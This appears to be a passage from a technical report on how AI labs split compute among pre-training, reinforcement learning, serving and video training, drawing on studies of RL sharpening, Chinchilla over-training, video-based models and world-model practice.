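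In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested how much it matters what a model learned before RL. They used arithmetic problems in which symbols replaced the numbers. In some, the model had to carry out a list of operations, and in others it had to recover an unknown starting value. They taught one model to work forwards through the steps, a second to work backwards, and a third to use either method. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

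After RL on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at around 60% and the backward-only model at around 50%. The model trained on both methods reached at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method to use for each problem. RL never produced a new method in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments. Each model had learned from only 2,048 supervised examples, so the content of those examples made a large difference with almost no change in the compute used before RL.

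Results on harder subjects are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on two separate maths skills after RL but usually failed when a problem needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better transfer in programming. It attributes this to code modules fitting together more directly than steps in a mathematical argument. But the models still solved almost none of the programming problems that needed a different kind of solution.

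Cursor's results are closer to commercial practice. During RL for Composer 2, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, suggests that the model was learning new solutions as well as favouring old ones. That may be right, but Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the RL-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so the comparison matters most when models are given many attempts.

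### What the dispute implies for spending

Shen and colleagues suggest that a lab should invest more in pre-training if RL mostly sharpens abilities the model already has, and more in RL if it can discover new ones. That is a reasonable starting point, but sharpening alone can justify a great deal of RL.

Suppose a base model completes a programming task in 5% of attempts and RL raises this to 80%. If software can check the result, the average number of attempts needed falls from 20 to 1.25. A lab that would have used 1,600 units of compute to serve its customers would now use 100. RL would reduce the lab's total compute as long as it took less than 1,500 units, even if pre-training had taken only 100. If RL made each attempt four times as long, the lab would still save 1,200 units when serving customers. When software can't check the result, more attempts help much less, since the customer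 has to find the good one.

If RL only sharpens existing abilities, its benefit runs out once the model reliably solves most of what its base could solve with many attempts, and the lab then needs a better base. If RL also discovers new abilities, it can continue for longer, but the experiments on combining skills suggest that the model must learn the component skills first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) got around this with a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the base model's limit, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256. The new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, whose own training also took compute.

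The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of RL depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. RL makes the model more reliable on tasks it can already solve and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond those. A lab could therefore sample its base model many times on each task to decide which stage should get more compute. If the model never succeeds, additional compute is probably better used for pre-training, mid-training or learning from a teacher model than for RL.

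The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes Cursor's direct test of whether a better base model helps RL in programming. Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model small, medium and large amounts of continued pre-training, then put each through the same short fine-tuning stage and RL run. The lower a version's error on Cursor's code before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

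This agrees with the chess and maths results, but it comes from only three versions, and the better ones had used more compute in total. To show that continued pre-training was the better use of compute, Cursor would have had to give the weaker versions enough extra RL to bring all three to the same total.

### Adding the cost of serving customers

A lab that sells access to its model also has to budget for serving it. In a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope guesses that labs will spend about a third of their compute budget on each of pre-training, RL and serving. His rough rule is that when one cost rises as another falls, the total is often lowest near the point where the two are equal.

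He starts from how much customers use a model. If it writes 50 million tokens a second for two months, it produces about 260 trillion tokens, which he rounds down to 200 trillion. He assumes that chips generating text achieve about 30% of the efficiency they achieve in pre-training. Applying the FLOP formulas from earlier to a model with 100 billion active parameters, and assuming that the lab trains on every rollout token, an equal three-way split looks like this:

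| Use | Tokens | FLOP | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 220 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | One third |
| RL | 105 trillion | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | One third |
| Serving customers | 200 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | One third |

Pope rounds more loosely and concludes only that all three token counts should be roughly similar. In the table, RL takes half of the training chip time but only 39% of the training FLOP.

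The rule can't settle the dispute between pre-training and RL, because it assumes that the two should get equal compute. In the toy model, an equal split is right only if *a* equals *b*. Patel suggested giving half the compute to serving and half to training, which would leave each training stage with a quarter. Pope accepted this as equally valid, and said that labs have better information than he does about how productive more RL would be.

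The argument is more useful for deciding how far a lab should shrink the model to save compute on rollouts and serving. Under the Chinchilla formula with its exponents for text, a lab that halves the size of a model at the Chinchilla balance needs 2.4 times as many tokens to reach the same log-perplexity. Pre-training then takes 21% more compute, but each token in rollouts and serving takes half as much. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its original size takes 11.5 times as many tokens and 2.9 times the pre-training compute, so further savings per token soon require much more pre-training.

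Pope's model is over-trained a hundredfold because it uses 200 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule of thumb gives 2 trillion for 100 billion parameters. By the Chinchilla formula, a model over-trained that far would be about a fifth the size of a balanced model with the same log-perplexity and would take 4.5 times the compute to pre-train. This much over-training minimises total compute when RL and serving together use three times as much as pre-training. Pre-training would then get a quarter of the total instead of Pope's third, though this calculation applies the Chinchilla formula far from the balance between model size and training tokens that it was designed to find.

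Disclosed models are over-trained too, but by less. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used nearly 1,000 tokens of pre-training and mid-training per active parameter, almost 50 times the rule of thumb, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used about 470, or 23 times. More over-training may make sense for a model with more customers. But Pope points out that a lab can't be sure its model will be good enough to release, so it should plan for fewer served tokens than a successful model would produce. If the lab gives the model a 50% chance of being used, the expected number of served tokens falls from 200 trillion to 100 trillion, which weakens the case for such a long pre-training run.

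A lab may not find enough text to reach Pope's figure of 200 trillion tokens, which is two-thirds of the estimated effective stock of public human text. A lab that fell short would have to make up the difference with repeated or synthetic text, or with other data such as video.

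## Whether learning from video improves general ability

Video can make up for scarce text only if it teaches a model something text would have taught it, or something equally useful. People who expect this often combine three claims: that training on video teaches a model to predict visual scenes and physical events, that it also improves the model's language and reasoning, and that it does so efficiently enough to justify a large share of a frontier training run. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A model could learn how a cup falls without getting any better at drafting a contract, or it could get slightly better at contracts but need more compute than any lab would use for that gain.

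### How models learn from video

The method closest to language modelling turns video into tokens. An encoder replaces each patch of a frame with an entry from a fixed dictionary, and the model predicts these entries one by one, as a language model predicts words. *VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 64,000 entries.

Diffusion works on a whole frame at once. During training, the developer mixes the encoded frame $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and asks the model how to get from the noise to the frame. Tong and colleagues used a version called flow matching:

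$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert v(z_t, t) - (z_0 - \epsilon)\rVert^2$$

The model receives pure noise at *t* = 0 and the clean frame at *t* = 1. Its output *v* is a prediction of the direction from the noise to the clean frame, based on earlier frames and any text. To generate a frame, the model starts from noise and takes 25 small steps in the directions it predicts. Each step requires a forward pass, so generating a frame takes about eight times as many FLOP as training on one.

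The V-JEPA models, which apply LeCun's JEPA design to video, predict abstract features instead. The developer hides part of a clip, and the model predicts the features that a second network, the teacher, assigns to the hidden part. The model and its teacher may settle on features that are easy to predict but leave out useful information. *InternVideo-Next*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, argues that V-JEPA has this problem.

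### One model for text and video

Most earlier models that handle both text and images started as trained language models, which makes it hard to tell what the visual data added. Tong and colleagues therefore trained theirs from scratch. Their standard model had 2.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active for each token, because text and visual tokens passed through partly separate layers. They trained on web text, YouTube and other videos, captioned images, and recordings of robots labelled with the robots' movements.

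The main comparison was between a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and others trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model with raw video predicted unseen web text slightly better than the text-only model. But every model with visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model on a second collection of text that was less like the training data.

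Captioned images hurt text prediction more than video did. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this rather than the images, because the kinds of captions that differed most from ordinary web text did the most harm.

So a lab can probably add a lot of video without making its model much worse at language. But the extra data doubled the compute and improved text prediction very little. The Chinchilla exponent implies that another 520 billion tokens of new text would instead have removed about 18% of the error caused by limited data. For language alone, new text is more useful than video while a lab can still get it.

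Their scaling experiments tell a similar story. At 10²¹ FLOP, the standard combined model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. With a mixture of experts, the result reversed, at 12.3 for the combined model and 12.0 for text alone. In log-perplexity, that is a gain of 0.022 in one design and a loss of 0.025 in the other. (If the 10²¹ FLOP include visual tokens, even a tie is a good result, because the combined model used only part of its compute on text.)

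In a set of smaller runs, Tong and colleagues trained models on 0 to 100 billion tokens each of text and images. Adding text consistently improved the images the model generated, but adding images barely changed how well it predicted text.

The best evidence for wider benefits comes from models trained to answer questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of these questions and 80 billion tokens of video, text or captioned images did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. Even unlabelled video helped. The 16 tests included maths and science problems with pictures, as well as reading charts and documents, but the average score doesn't show whether the model improved at reasoning or only at perception. Plain text also helped, so some of the benefit came from more varied training data and not from anything special about video.

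### Navigation with 1% specialised data

Tong and colleagues also tested whether ordinary video teaches a model to predict the results of a robot's movements. They gave the model four frames from the robot's camera and a movement written as text, and trained it to predict the next view. To plan a route, a program sampled 120 possible sequences of movements, used the model to predict the final view from each, and searched for the sequence whose final view most resembled a picture of the goal.

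A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Text and captioned images also helped, but video helped most. When the total was fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive at a 1% share of navigation data, or 2 billion tokens, and larger shares brought almost no further gain.

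This is useful for training robots, because robot recordings are scarce and general video is plentiful. But each plan covered only eight steps, or two seconds of movement. Predicting the view after two seconds is much easier than finding a way through an unfamiliar building, where the robot has to remember what it saw several minutes earlier.

The model could also follow commands in plain English, such as "get out of the shadow!", although the movements in its training were all given as numbers. Again, knowledge from language improved what the model did with pictures. The published examples are striking, but Tong and colleagues give no success rate for these commands.

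### What the small models leave untested

Training the standard model on all 1.04 trillion tokens took about 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP frontier run. Models of this size can't do much difficult reasoning whether or not they train on video, so Tong and colleagues judged their language ability by perplexity alone.

Perplexity could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on understanding how objects move, and training on video doubles the probability the model gives to each of those tokens. Log-perplexity would fall by only 0.0007, far too little to notice in these experiments, yet the model might be much better at answering written questions about machinery. A fairer test would train two models on the same text, add video for only one of them, and compare their answers to the same written problems in physics, geometry and planning.

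The visual input also carried some influence from language, because most of Tong and colleagues' experiments used SigLIP 2, an image encoder that had already learned from captioned images and that they didn't train further. When they used raw pixels instead, the model generated worse images, but it answered questions about images nearly as well and predicted text slightly better than with any encoder. So the finding that video did no harm probably doesn't depend on the encoder.

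They also left out RL, although they expect it to improve such models greatly. This may be the most important gap for the division of compute, because training on video might help a base model learn faster during RL on tasks that involve screens or physical objects, even if it doesn't improve the model's text prediction at all. If so, video would make both pre-training and post-training more productive.

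#### How much visual data a larger model would need

In Tong and colleagues' standard models, the best ratio of visual to text tokens rises about 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. With a mixture of experts, the best number of tokens grew as $C^{0.59}$ for language and $C^{0.64}$ for vision, and the best number of active parameters as $C^{0.41}$ and $C^{0.36}$. The ratio of visual to text tokens then grows as

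$$N^{0.64/0.36 \,-\, 0.59/0.41} \approx N^{0.34}$$

From 1 billion to 100 billion active parameters, the best ratio of vision to text tokens now increases about 5-fold instead of 14-fold. If the small model did best with equal amounts, vision would take 83% of the large model's pre-training tokens instead of 93%. That is still most of the compute, but the extrapolation deserves little confidence when one design choice changes it this much. An earlier 2025 scaling study by Shukor and colleagues covered only models that take in images and write text, so it doesn't show how a model that also predicts video would scale.

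In the mixture-of-experts model, which has 256 experts per layer, many more experts came to specialise in text than in vision, particularly in the early layers. Later layers had more experts that handled both, so most of the shared processing seems to happen late in the network. This may partly explain why visual data had so little effect on text, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Go and robot control from video alone

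Ren and colleagues asked how much a model could learn with almost no language. They turned 10 million 9-by-9 Go games into videos and trained models with up to 300 million parameters to predict the next frame. A small separate network, trained on labelled examples, then converted each predicted frame into a move.

When trained on raw video, the largest model made legal moves 99.6% of the time but didn't play very well. Ren and colleagues traced the problem to how the model represented change. A move adds one stone, but the model has to predict tokens for the whole picture. The researchers added a network that compresses the changes over the next several frames into a few codes, and trained the main model to predict those codes along with the next frame.

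| Player | Learned from | Chose the best move | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 300 million parameters | Lists of board positions | 87.2% | 2308 |
| Transformer, 300 million parameters | Raw video | 58.9% | 1998 |
| VideoWorld, 300 million parameters | Video with codes for changes | 88.1% | 2317 |
| KataGo, tuned to 5-dan human level | RL, with search during play | 83.7% | 2253 |

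The raw-video model is rated 310 points below the model trained on board positions, so it would score about 14% in games between them. With the codes, the video model did about as well as the board-position model. Video contained enough information to learn Go, but training on it had no clear advantage over training on a much shorter record of the same games.

In tests, a smaller model chose the best move 44.3% of the time when it predicted only frames of the board, 78.6% when it predicted only compact codes, and 80.9% when it predicted both. Nearly all the improvement came from the codes, and predicting frames as well added only 2.3 points.

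The video model's skill came from KataGo, a Go program trained with RL. Some of the games were KataGo playing itself, and in the human games, Ren and colleagues replaced people's moves with moves KataGo chose. A small model trained on the human games chose the best move 75.7% of the time with these replacements and 34.8% without them. The video model needed no rewards because KataGo had already been trained with RL. Relying on a teacher in the same way kept RL compute low in Nvidia's and Microsoft's early reasoning models.

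The robot results were weaker. In a simulated room, a model trained on raw video completed 17% to 24% of tasks, depending on the kind of task, and VideoWorld completed 56% to 75%. A model trained on both video and the correct actions completed 75% to 96%. VideoWorld nearly matched that model after training on 30,000 more recordings, which suggests that more video can replace labelled actions, at least in a simulator with a few kinds of objects.

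*VideoWorld 2* (2026) reports that in unfamiliar environments, the appearance of the original model's predicted scenes drifts and its movements go wrong. The newer system uses a pre-trained video generator to handle the appearance of scenes, so its codes can mainly represent movement. It attempts multi-stage craft tasks that last about a minute.

### Predicting features instead of frames

Wang and colleagues tested what a model gains from predicting features by training on unlabelled video and measuring the results on two benchmarks. Kinetics-400 requires the model to identify the action in a clip, and the people and objects in a single frame are often enough to do this. Something-Something v2 depends much more on movement. These are the scores of their smaller model with a simple classifier on top.

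| Training | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in hidden pixels | 47.2% | 28.1% |
| Copy the features of an image encoder trained on captions | 70.7% | 32.1% |
| Do both, with an improved decoder and predictor | 75.8% | 36.9% |
| Then predict features of hidden video | 76.9% | 56.9% |

The encoder trained on captions supplied most of what the model needed to recognise people and objects. Predicting features then raised scores by 20 points on movement but only about 1 on naming actions. So the model learned something from video that it had not learned from captions, and it learned this better by predicting features than by predicting pixels.

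The largest InternVideo-Next model trained on a twentieth as many clips as V-JEPA 2 and, with a more elaborate classifier, scored 88.4% and 73.0%, compared with 83.3% and 72.0% for V-JEPA 2. But InternVideo-Next also learned from an encoder trained on captions, which V-JEPA 2 did not, and Wang and colleagues started its predictor from part of a text model. Calling the system "video only" therefore understates how much language contributed to it.

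The training also took little compute. It used 9,700 GPU-hours, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP if Nvidia's A100 chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed. The result is a specialised model for understanding video, and none of these scores shows whether the same training would improve a language model's reasoning.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that Google's video generator Veo 3 can learn and reason "zero-shot", meaning on tasks it was not specifically trained for. For example, a user can give it a picture of a maze and ask for a video of something moving through it to the exit. A correct video would be good evidence that learning to generate video involves some planning. It would not show that the training helps with written problems, because the model answers with a video and a separate language model does not improve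 as a result.

### Text records what people have already worked out

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave the best-known explanation of why video has lagged behind text. He imagined pointing a camera out of the window. A model could predict the scene better by learning how pedestrians behave or how water and ice move in the clouds, and it could put a great deal of effort into the clouds before it learned anything about the people. People write text, so it mostly contains what they thought worth mentioning.

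Levine goes further in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, an essay quoted by latentnumber (2025). He suggests that language models may copy the results of human thinking from text rather than learn about the world as people do. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video model can't take that shortcut, because a video of a falling apple doesn't include Newton's explanation of why it falls.

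If Levine is right, the success of predicting text is a poor guide to what predicting video will achieve, even with the same kind of model and much more data. A written solution to a sum shows every step of the reasoning, while a video of someone doing the sum in their head may show little more than a person sitting still. A video of them writing out the solution would show the steps too, but the model would then be learning from text again, using much more compute.

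Patel reported a related explanation from a researcher at Google DeepMind. Training on images and video doesn't seem to make models much better at text, and the researcher thought this was because models receive pictures as compressed pixels, without the high-level meaning that words carry. If so, a better image encoder should help text more. But Tong and colleagues found that text prediction was similar with every encoder they tried, and slightly best with raw pixels, which carry the least ready-made meaning. Their models may have been too small to show a difference.

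### Replies to Levine

Levine still thinks video could be useful, because a robot's goal determines which parts of a scene matter to it. He compares this to watching sport for a year, which you would learn much more from if you knew from the start that you would have to play tennis afterwards. He says that adding web data to robot training already helps robots generalise, and he expects models that act in the world to eventually make better use of video.

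This reply supports learning from video, but not necessarily starting with a huge stage of passive prediction. If a model needs goals to pick out what matters in a video, a lab might do better to have it act and practise early, and return to the video later. Some of the compute would then go to practice.

Another reply is that developers can remove irrelevant detail themselves. The compact codes in VideoWorld and the features in InternVideo-Next both do this, with large gains. But in VideoWorld's Go videos, almost nothing changes except the stones, so a network that compresses change will capture the moves. Isolating the useful detail is probably harder in a video of a busy street, where the largest changes may be passing cars and moving shadows while the important one is a driver glancing over her shoulder.

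Removing detail can also remove useful information. Tong and colleagues found that from the first layer of SigLIP 2 to the last, accuracy at naming objects rose from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the quality of images reconstructed from its features fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, about a sevenfold increase in squared error. The last layer's features are well suited to naming a cup, but a robot that has to pick it up may need some of the detail they have lost.

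Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video contains important physical information that is hard to express in language. That is surely true of some skills, such as tying a complicated knot, which few people could learn from written instructions alone. It is less clear how much of this knowledge matters for the coding, research and office work that labs now sell most heavily.

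Video could also take models beyond what people know. A model that copies human thinking may have trouble going past it, whereas the physical world contains patterns nobody has described. But RL can also do this, as it did in Go, and it lets a model test whether a new idea works. A model learning from ordinary video can't change one thing and watch the result, because the video only shows what happened.

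### Overlap and visual detail

Much of what video could teach a model is already in text. People have written that glass breaks, ice is slippery and dropped cups fall. A model that has read about these things many times may learn only a little from seeing them.

Some researchers think the overlap goes deeper. Quanta Magazine describes an MIT team's "Platonic representation hypothesis", that very different models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the world. If so, a language model may already have much of the structure that a video model would learn. The hypothesis also gives some hope for transfer, because learning should be easier to share between models that represent the world alike. It doesn't predict how much *new* knowledge a lab would get from a given amount of video.

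Video uses far more tokens than text to convey knowledge that both contain. At one frame a second and 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video makes about 920,000 tokens, while a transcript of an hour of speech makes about 11,000. In a lecture, most of the general knowledge is in the words, and the pictures use about 85 times as many tokens to add a few diagrams. In a video of someone repairing a bicycle, the pictures may be worth the extra tokens, though one frame a second will miss some of the hand movements.

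A lab can avoid part of this waste by choosing which videos to train on as pictures. It might use transcripts for lectures and interviews, and use the pictures only for sports, repairs, cooking and driving. But the more carefully it chooses, the less compute the video will take.

### Whether the benefit justifies frontier-scale compute

Running short of new text doesn't yet force a lab to use video for its language ability, because it can go through good text up to four times with little loss. If a lab could obtain the whole estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens, four passes with a 100-billion-parameter model would take

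$$6\times10^{11} \times 4 \times 3\times10^{14} \approx 7\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is most of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. No lab can obtain all of it, and the later text would be worse than the best. Still, video has to compete with a second, third and fourth pass over good text, as well as with synthetic text and more RL.

On present evidence, a lab that only cared about written work would usually gain more by spending its compute on something other than video. Tong and colleagues roughly doubled their compute by adding visual data and saw almost no change in text prediction. Video is much more useful if the lab wants its model to understand images, plan movements or control robots. Those abilities might be very valuable, but the experiments achieved them with very little compute. Navigation needed 200 billion tokens in all, or 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

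Larger models may well get more out of video than these small ones. Training on text could have drawn a similar complaint in 2018, because language models gained many of their most valuable abilities only at a scale far beyond the first experiments. But labs now have other proven uses for the compute. A lab considering 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of video needs to expect more from it than from the same amount of RL, and nobody has published a comparison of the two near that scale.

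A test that needs less compute would be to train models at three or four sizes, up to perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, with and without video, and then give them all the same RL. If video raised scores on written reasoning tests, and raised them more in larger models, the case for a frontier-scale run would be much stronger. If that gain stayed near zero while visual skills improved, labs would have good reason to add only as much video as those skills require.

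### Where developers put video training

A lab that trains heavily on video may not train its general model on it. Video generators have usually been separate systems, such as Luma's Dream Machine in 2024, which Midha and Song discuss. OpenAI also built Sora with its own team and a different kind of model. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles contrasts Sora's diffusion transformer with language models that generate one token at a time.

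This separate spending can be large. Denain and Wu's figures imply that nearly half of what MiniMax spent on final training runs went to its Hailuo video models, though the estimate is very uncertain.

OpenAI, by contrast, closed Sora partly to free capacity for other work. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that the compute for a ten-second clip from a leading video model costs roughly $1.30, and says that quality falls quickly after fifteen seconds. These problems with selling video don't show that training on it is useless, but they do remove one source of revenue that might have paid for very large video models.

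General models are the main alternative. The clearest recent example is Moonshot's continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text and visual data, which is much larger than any of the experiments above. The total doesn't separate video from still images or text, so the compute used for video could be anywhere from small to substantial. Moonshot added this data after pre-training K2, so the model had already learned from text.

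Robotics companies likewise tend to build on language models. Levine's company starts from Gemma, an open model from Google, and adds a component that produces movements. He values such models for their prior knowledge about the world, most of which comes from training that someone else has already done. In 2025, the company's own dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets for general models that handle text and images. Patel put the robot model at about 2 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on even 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of a frontier run.

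Pre-training's share of a general model's compute depends partly on whether the company trains on video in that model or in a separate one. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train a general model, 7 × 10²⁶ on its RL, and 2 × 10²⁶ to pre-train a separate video generator. Pre-training takes 30% of the general model's compute but 42% of the company's training compute. If the company later moved the video data into the general model and kept the amounts the same, the model's own pre-training share would rise to 42%, although the company's total pre-training compute would be unchanged.

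## Methods that blur the line between the stages

Pre-training and post-training are getting harder to tell apart, which makes it harder to say how compute is split between them. Researchers now run RL on ordinary text, developers put agents' attempts into pre-training data, and some robots practise using models that predict what their cameras will see. Each stage's reported share of compute can therefore depend heavily on how analysts classify these methods.

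### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

RL needs tasks with checkable answers, which are scarce, while ordinary text is plentiful. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft, turned ordinary text into such tasks. They cut a passage off partway through and had the model reason about what comes next before predicting it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

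The model makes eight attempts at each position, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Suppose the attempts average 1,000 tokens and the developer trains on all of them, at 8*N* FLOP per token. Learning from one token of text then takes 64,000*N* FLOP, about 11,000 times the 6*N* of ordinary pre-training, so applying the method to one token in 11,000 would double the compute used on a corpus. If every attempt ran to the maximum length, the ratio would be 87,000. Dong and colleagues used a small model to find the tokens that were hard to predict, and skipped the easy ones.

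On the hardest tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%. After both models received the same further RL, the new model scored 58.3% on 200 questions with checkable answers, against 52.7% for the starting model, a difference of 11 questions. But the starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, and the training text was all maths, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could replace much of ordinary pre-training.

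Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a project led by Nvidia, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. The model writes a thought *c* and then predicts the real next token *x*. Its reward is

$$r = \ln p(x \mid \text{context}, c) - \ln \bar{p}(x \mid \text{context})$$

where $\bar{p}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.4, the reward is 0.69. If the thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −0.69.

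The researchers rewarded thoughts about only one random token per document, with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. They estimated that training on 170 million tokens of text this way took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion, 35 times as many. The run covered about 102,000 documents, so each rewarded token took as much compute as ordinary training on about 59,000 tokens.

RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on maths and science tests from 34.2% to 43.4%, while ordinary training on 6 billion tokens from the same collection raised it to only 38.0%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the 35-fold figure an upper bound because generating a token takes a third of the compute of training on one. However, RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, which brings the total to 8*N* per token, so it may have used up to a third more compute than the comparison run.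 Correcting for this would probably change the result little, since even 35 times as much ordinary training added only 3 points.

The lead shrank once the models went through ordinary post-training. In a separate run on a billion tokens, RLP led ordinary training on the same text by 5.2 points before post-training and 2.6 points afterwards, despite using far more compute. With a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP's lead over the standard base model fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Apparently, post-training would have taught these models much of what they learned from RLP anyway. A lab could therefore move some of this learning, and the compute for it, from one stage to the other.

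Later versions change how the reward works. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts a whole sentence or reasoning step, and a second model judges whether it matches the original, because requiring an exact match was too strict. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a stronger, already post-trained model to rewrite pre-training text and judge possible continuations. The compute for running that stronger model could reasonably be counted under either stage. The gains aren't always large, and *LoopRPT* (2026), which applies the idea to models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, reports improvements of less than a point on each of five general benchmarks.

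#### Starting RL before pre-training ends

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model while pre-training it on 50 billion tokens, then ran RL with maths problems on each version. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on very early versions failed to improve. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

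RL alone also raised pass@32, whereas RL after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, not RL itself, narrows the range of answers a model explores. That may explain part of the sharpening other researchers have found, although 32 attempts could be too few to show all of it.

If a lab paused pre-training for a round of RL and then resumed it, the lab could no longer define post-training as the last stage. Song and colleagues go further and replace the separate stages with training on a changing mixture of documents, demonstrations and the model's own correct answers, all with the same prediction loss. Each correct answer gets a weight of one divided by the model's success rate on that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each correct answer gets a weight of 4 and the failures get zero.

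With a 124-million-parameter model and all training compute counted together, the mixed method was most accurate at the smallest and largest budgets tested, while training in conventional stages did better at budgets in between. An analyst could still divide such a system's compute by data source, but not by date or learning rule.

### Putting agents' attempts into pre-training data

Developers usually discard rollouts after the RL update that used them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), which studies rollouts as a record of what a model learned. A lab can instead add the successful ones to its next pre-training corpus. This is attractive because the lab has already paid to generate them and its next base model has not yet learned from them.

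*No Second Run* (2026) describes a closely related practice, in which agents attempt tasks specifically to generate pre-training data. The developers converted more than 84% of the pull requests they started with, which are proposed changes to existing software, into tasks with working environments and tests. After filtering, they kept 1.1 million of the agents' attempts, averaging 91,000 tokens each and totaling more than 100 billion. Attempts from other sources brought the total to 134 billion tokens.

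For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating 100 billion tokens takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, and pre-training on them once takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. If filtering removes four-fifths of what the agents write, generating enough to keep 100 billion tokens takes 10²³ FLOP, more than pre-training on them does. Even then, generation uses only a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP frontier run.

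Reusing rollouts from a large RL run would matter more. A lab that generated 100 trillion rollout tokens for one model and kept a tenth of them would have 10 trillion tokens for pre-training the next. Adding them to a corpus of 50 trillion text tokens would enlarge it by a fifth. The new model would also get some of the benefit of its predecessor's RL, but the compute used to train it on the rollouts would count as pre-training.

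### Mid-training as preparation for RL

Developers increasingly use mid-training to make RL work, and *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparing models for post-training as one of the stage's purposes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main experiment, in which the same RL recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training, which contained a lot of worked reasoning. Qwen already showed behaviours such as checking its work and backtracking, which RL could reinforce.

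Developers can add such habits deliberately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research in which a model that had stopped improving under RL began to improve well after continued pre-training on text rich in particular reasoning behaviours. It also reviews a study in which using part of a fixed compute budget for mid-training helped the model generalise better after RL.

Suitable data can also go into pre-training from the start. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion maths-heavy tokens to their original 50 billion. RL then brought larger gains on difficult maths problems than it did for a model four times the size trained on only the original data. The extra tokens increased pre-training compute by 20%, while the larger model needed four times the original compute.

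Testing models before RL can therefore be misleading about which will be best after it. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, a conventionally trained model was more accurate before RL than any model trained on their mixtures, but the best of those models overtook it after RL.

Post-training's share of compute can change by several percentage points depending on whether it includes mid-training. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens in the main run for MAI-Thinking-1 and 3.55 trillion in mid-training. Suppose RL had then taken a third as much compute as the main run. Post-training's share would be 23% with mid-training counted as pre-training, and 31% with it counted as post-training. Dividing mid-training between the two stages by type of data would not be simple either, because developers often repeat earlier training data so that the model doesn't forget it. In *Priming Base Models for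 Agentic Post-Training* (2026), this repeated data makes up a fifth of the mid-training data.

### Practising inside a world model

Once a developer has trained a world model on video and records of actions, an agent can practise in it instead of in the real environment. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next view, and the agent chooses again. *AcceRL* (2026) describes a version for robots in which one real attempt supplies starting scenes for many attempts inside the world model. A second model estimates the chance of success after each step, and the robot's reward is the change in that estimate.

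The best-known example is Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that Dreamer 4's world model learned largely from existing video and action data, and that an agent then learned to play Minecraft through RL inside that model.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) measured how RL with feedback from a world model affected a real robot that had first learned by supervised fine-tuning.

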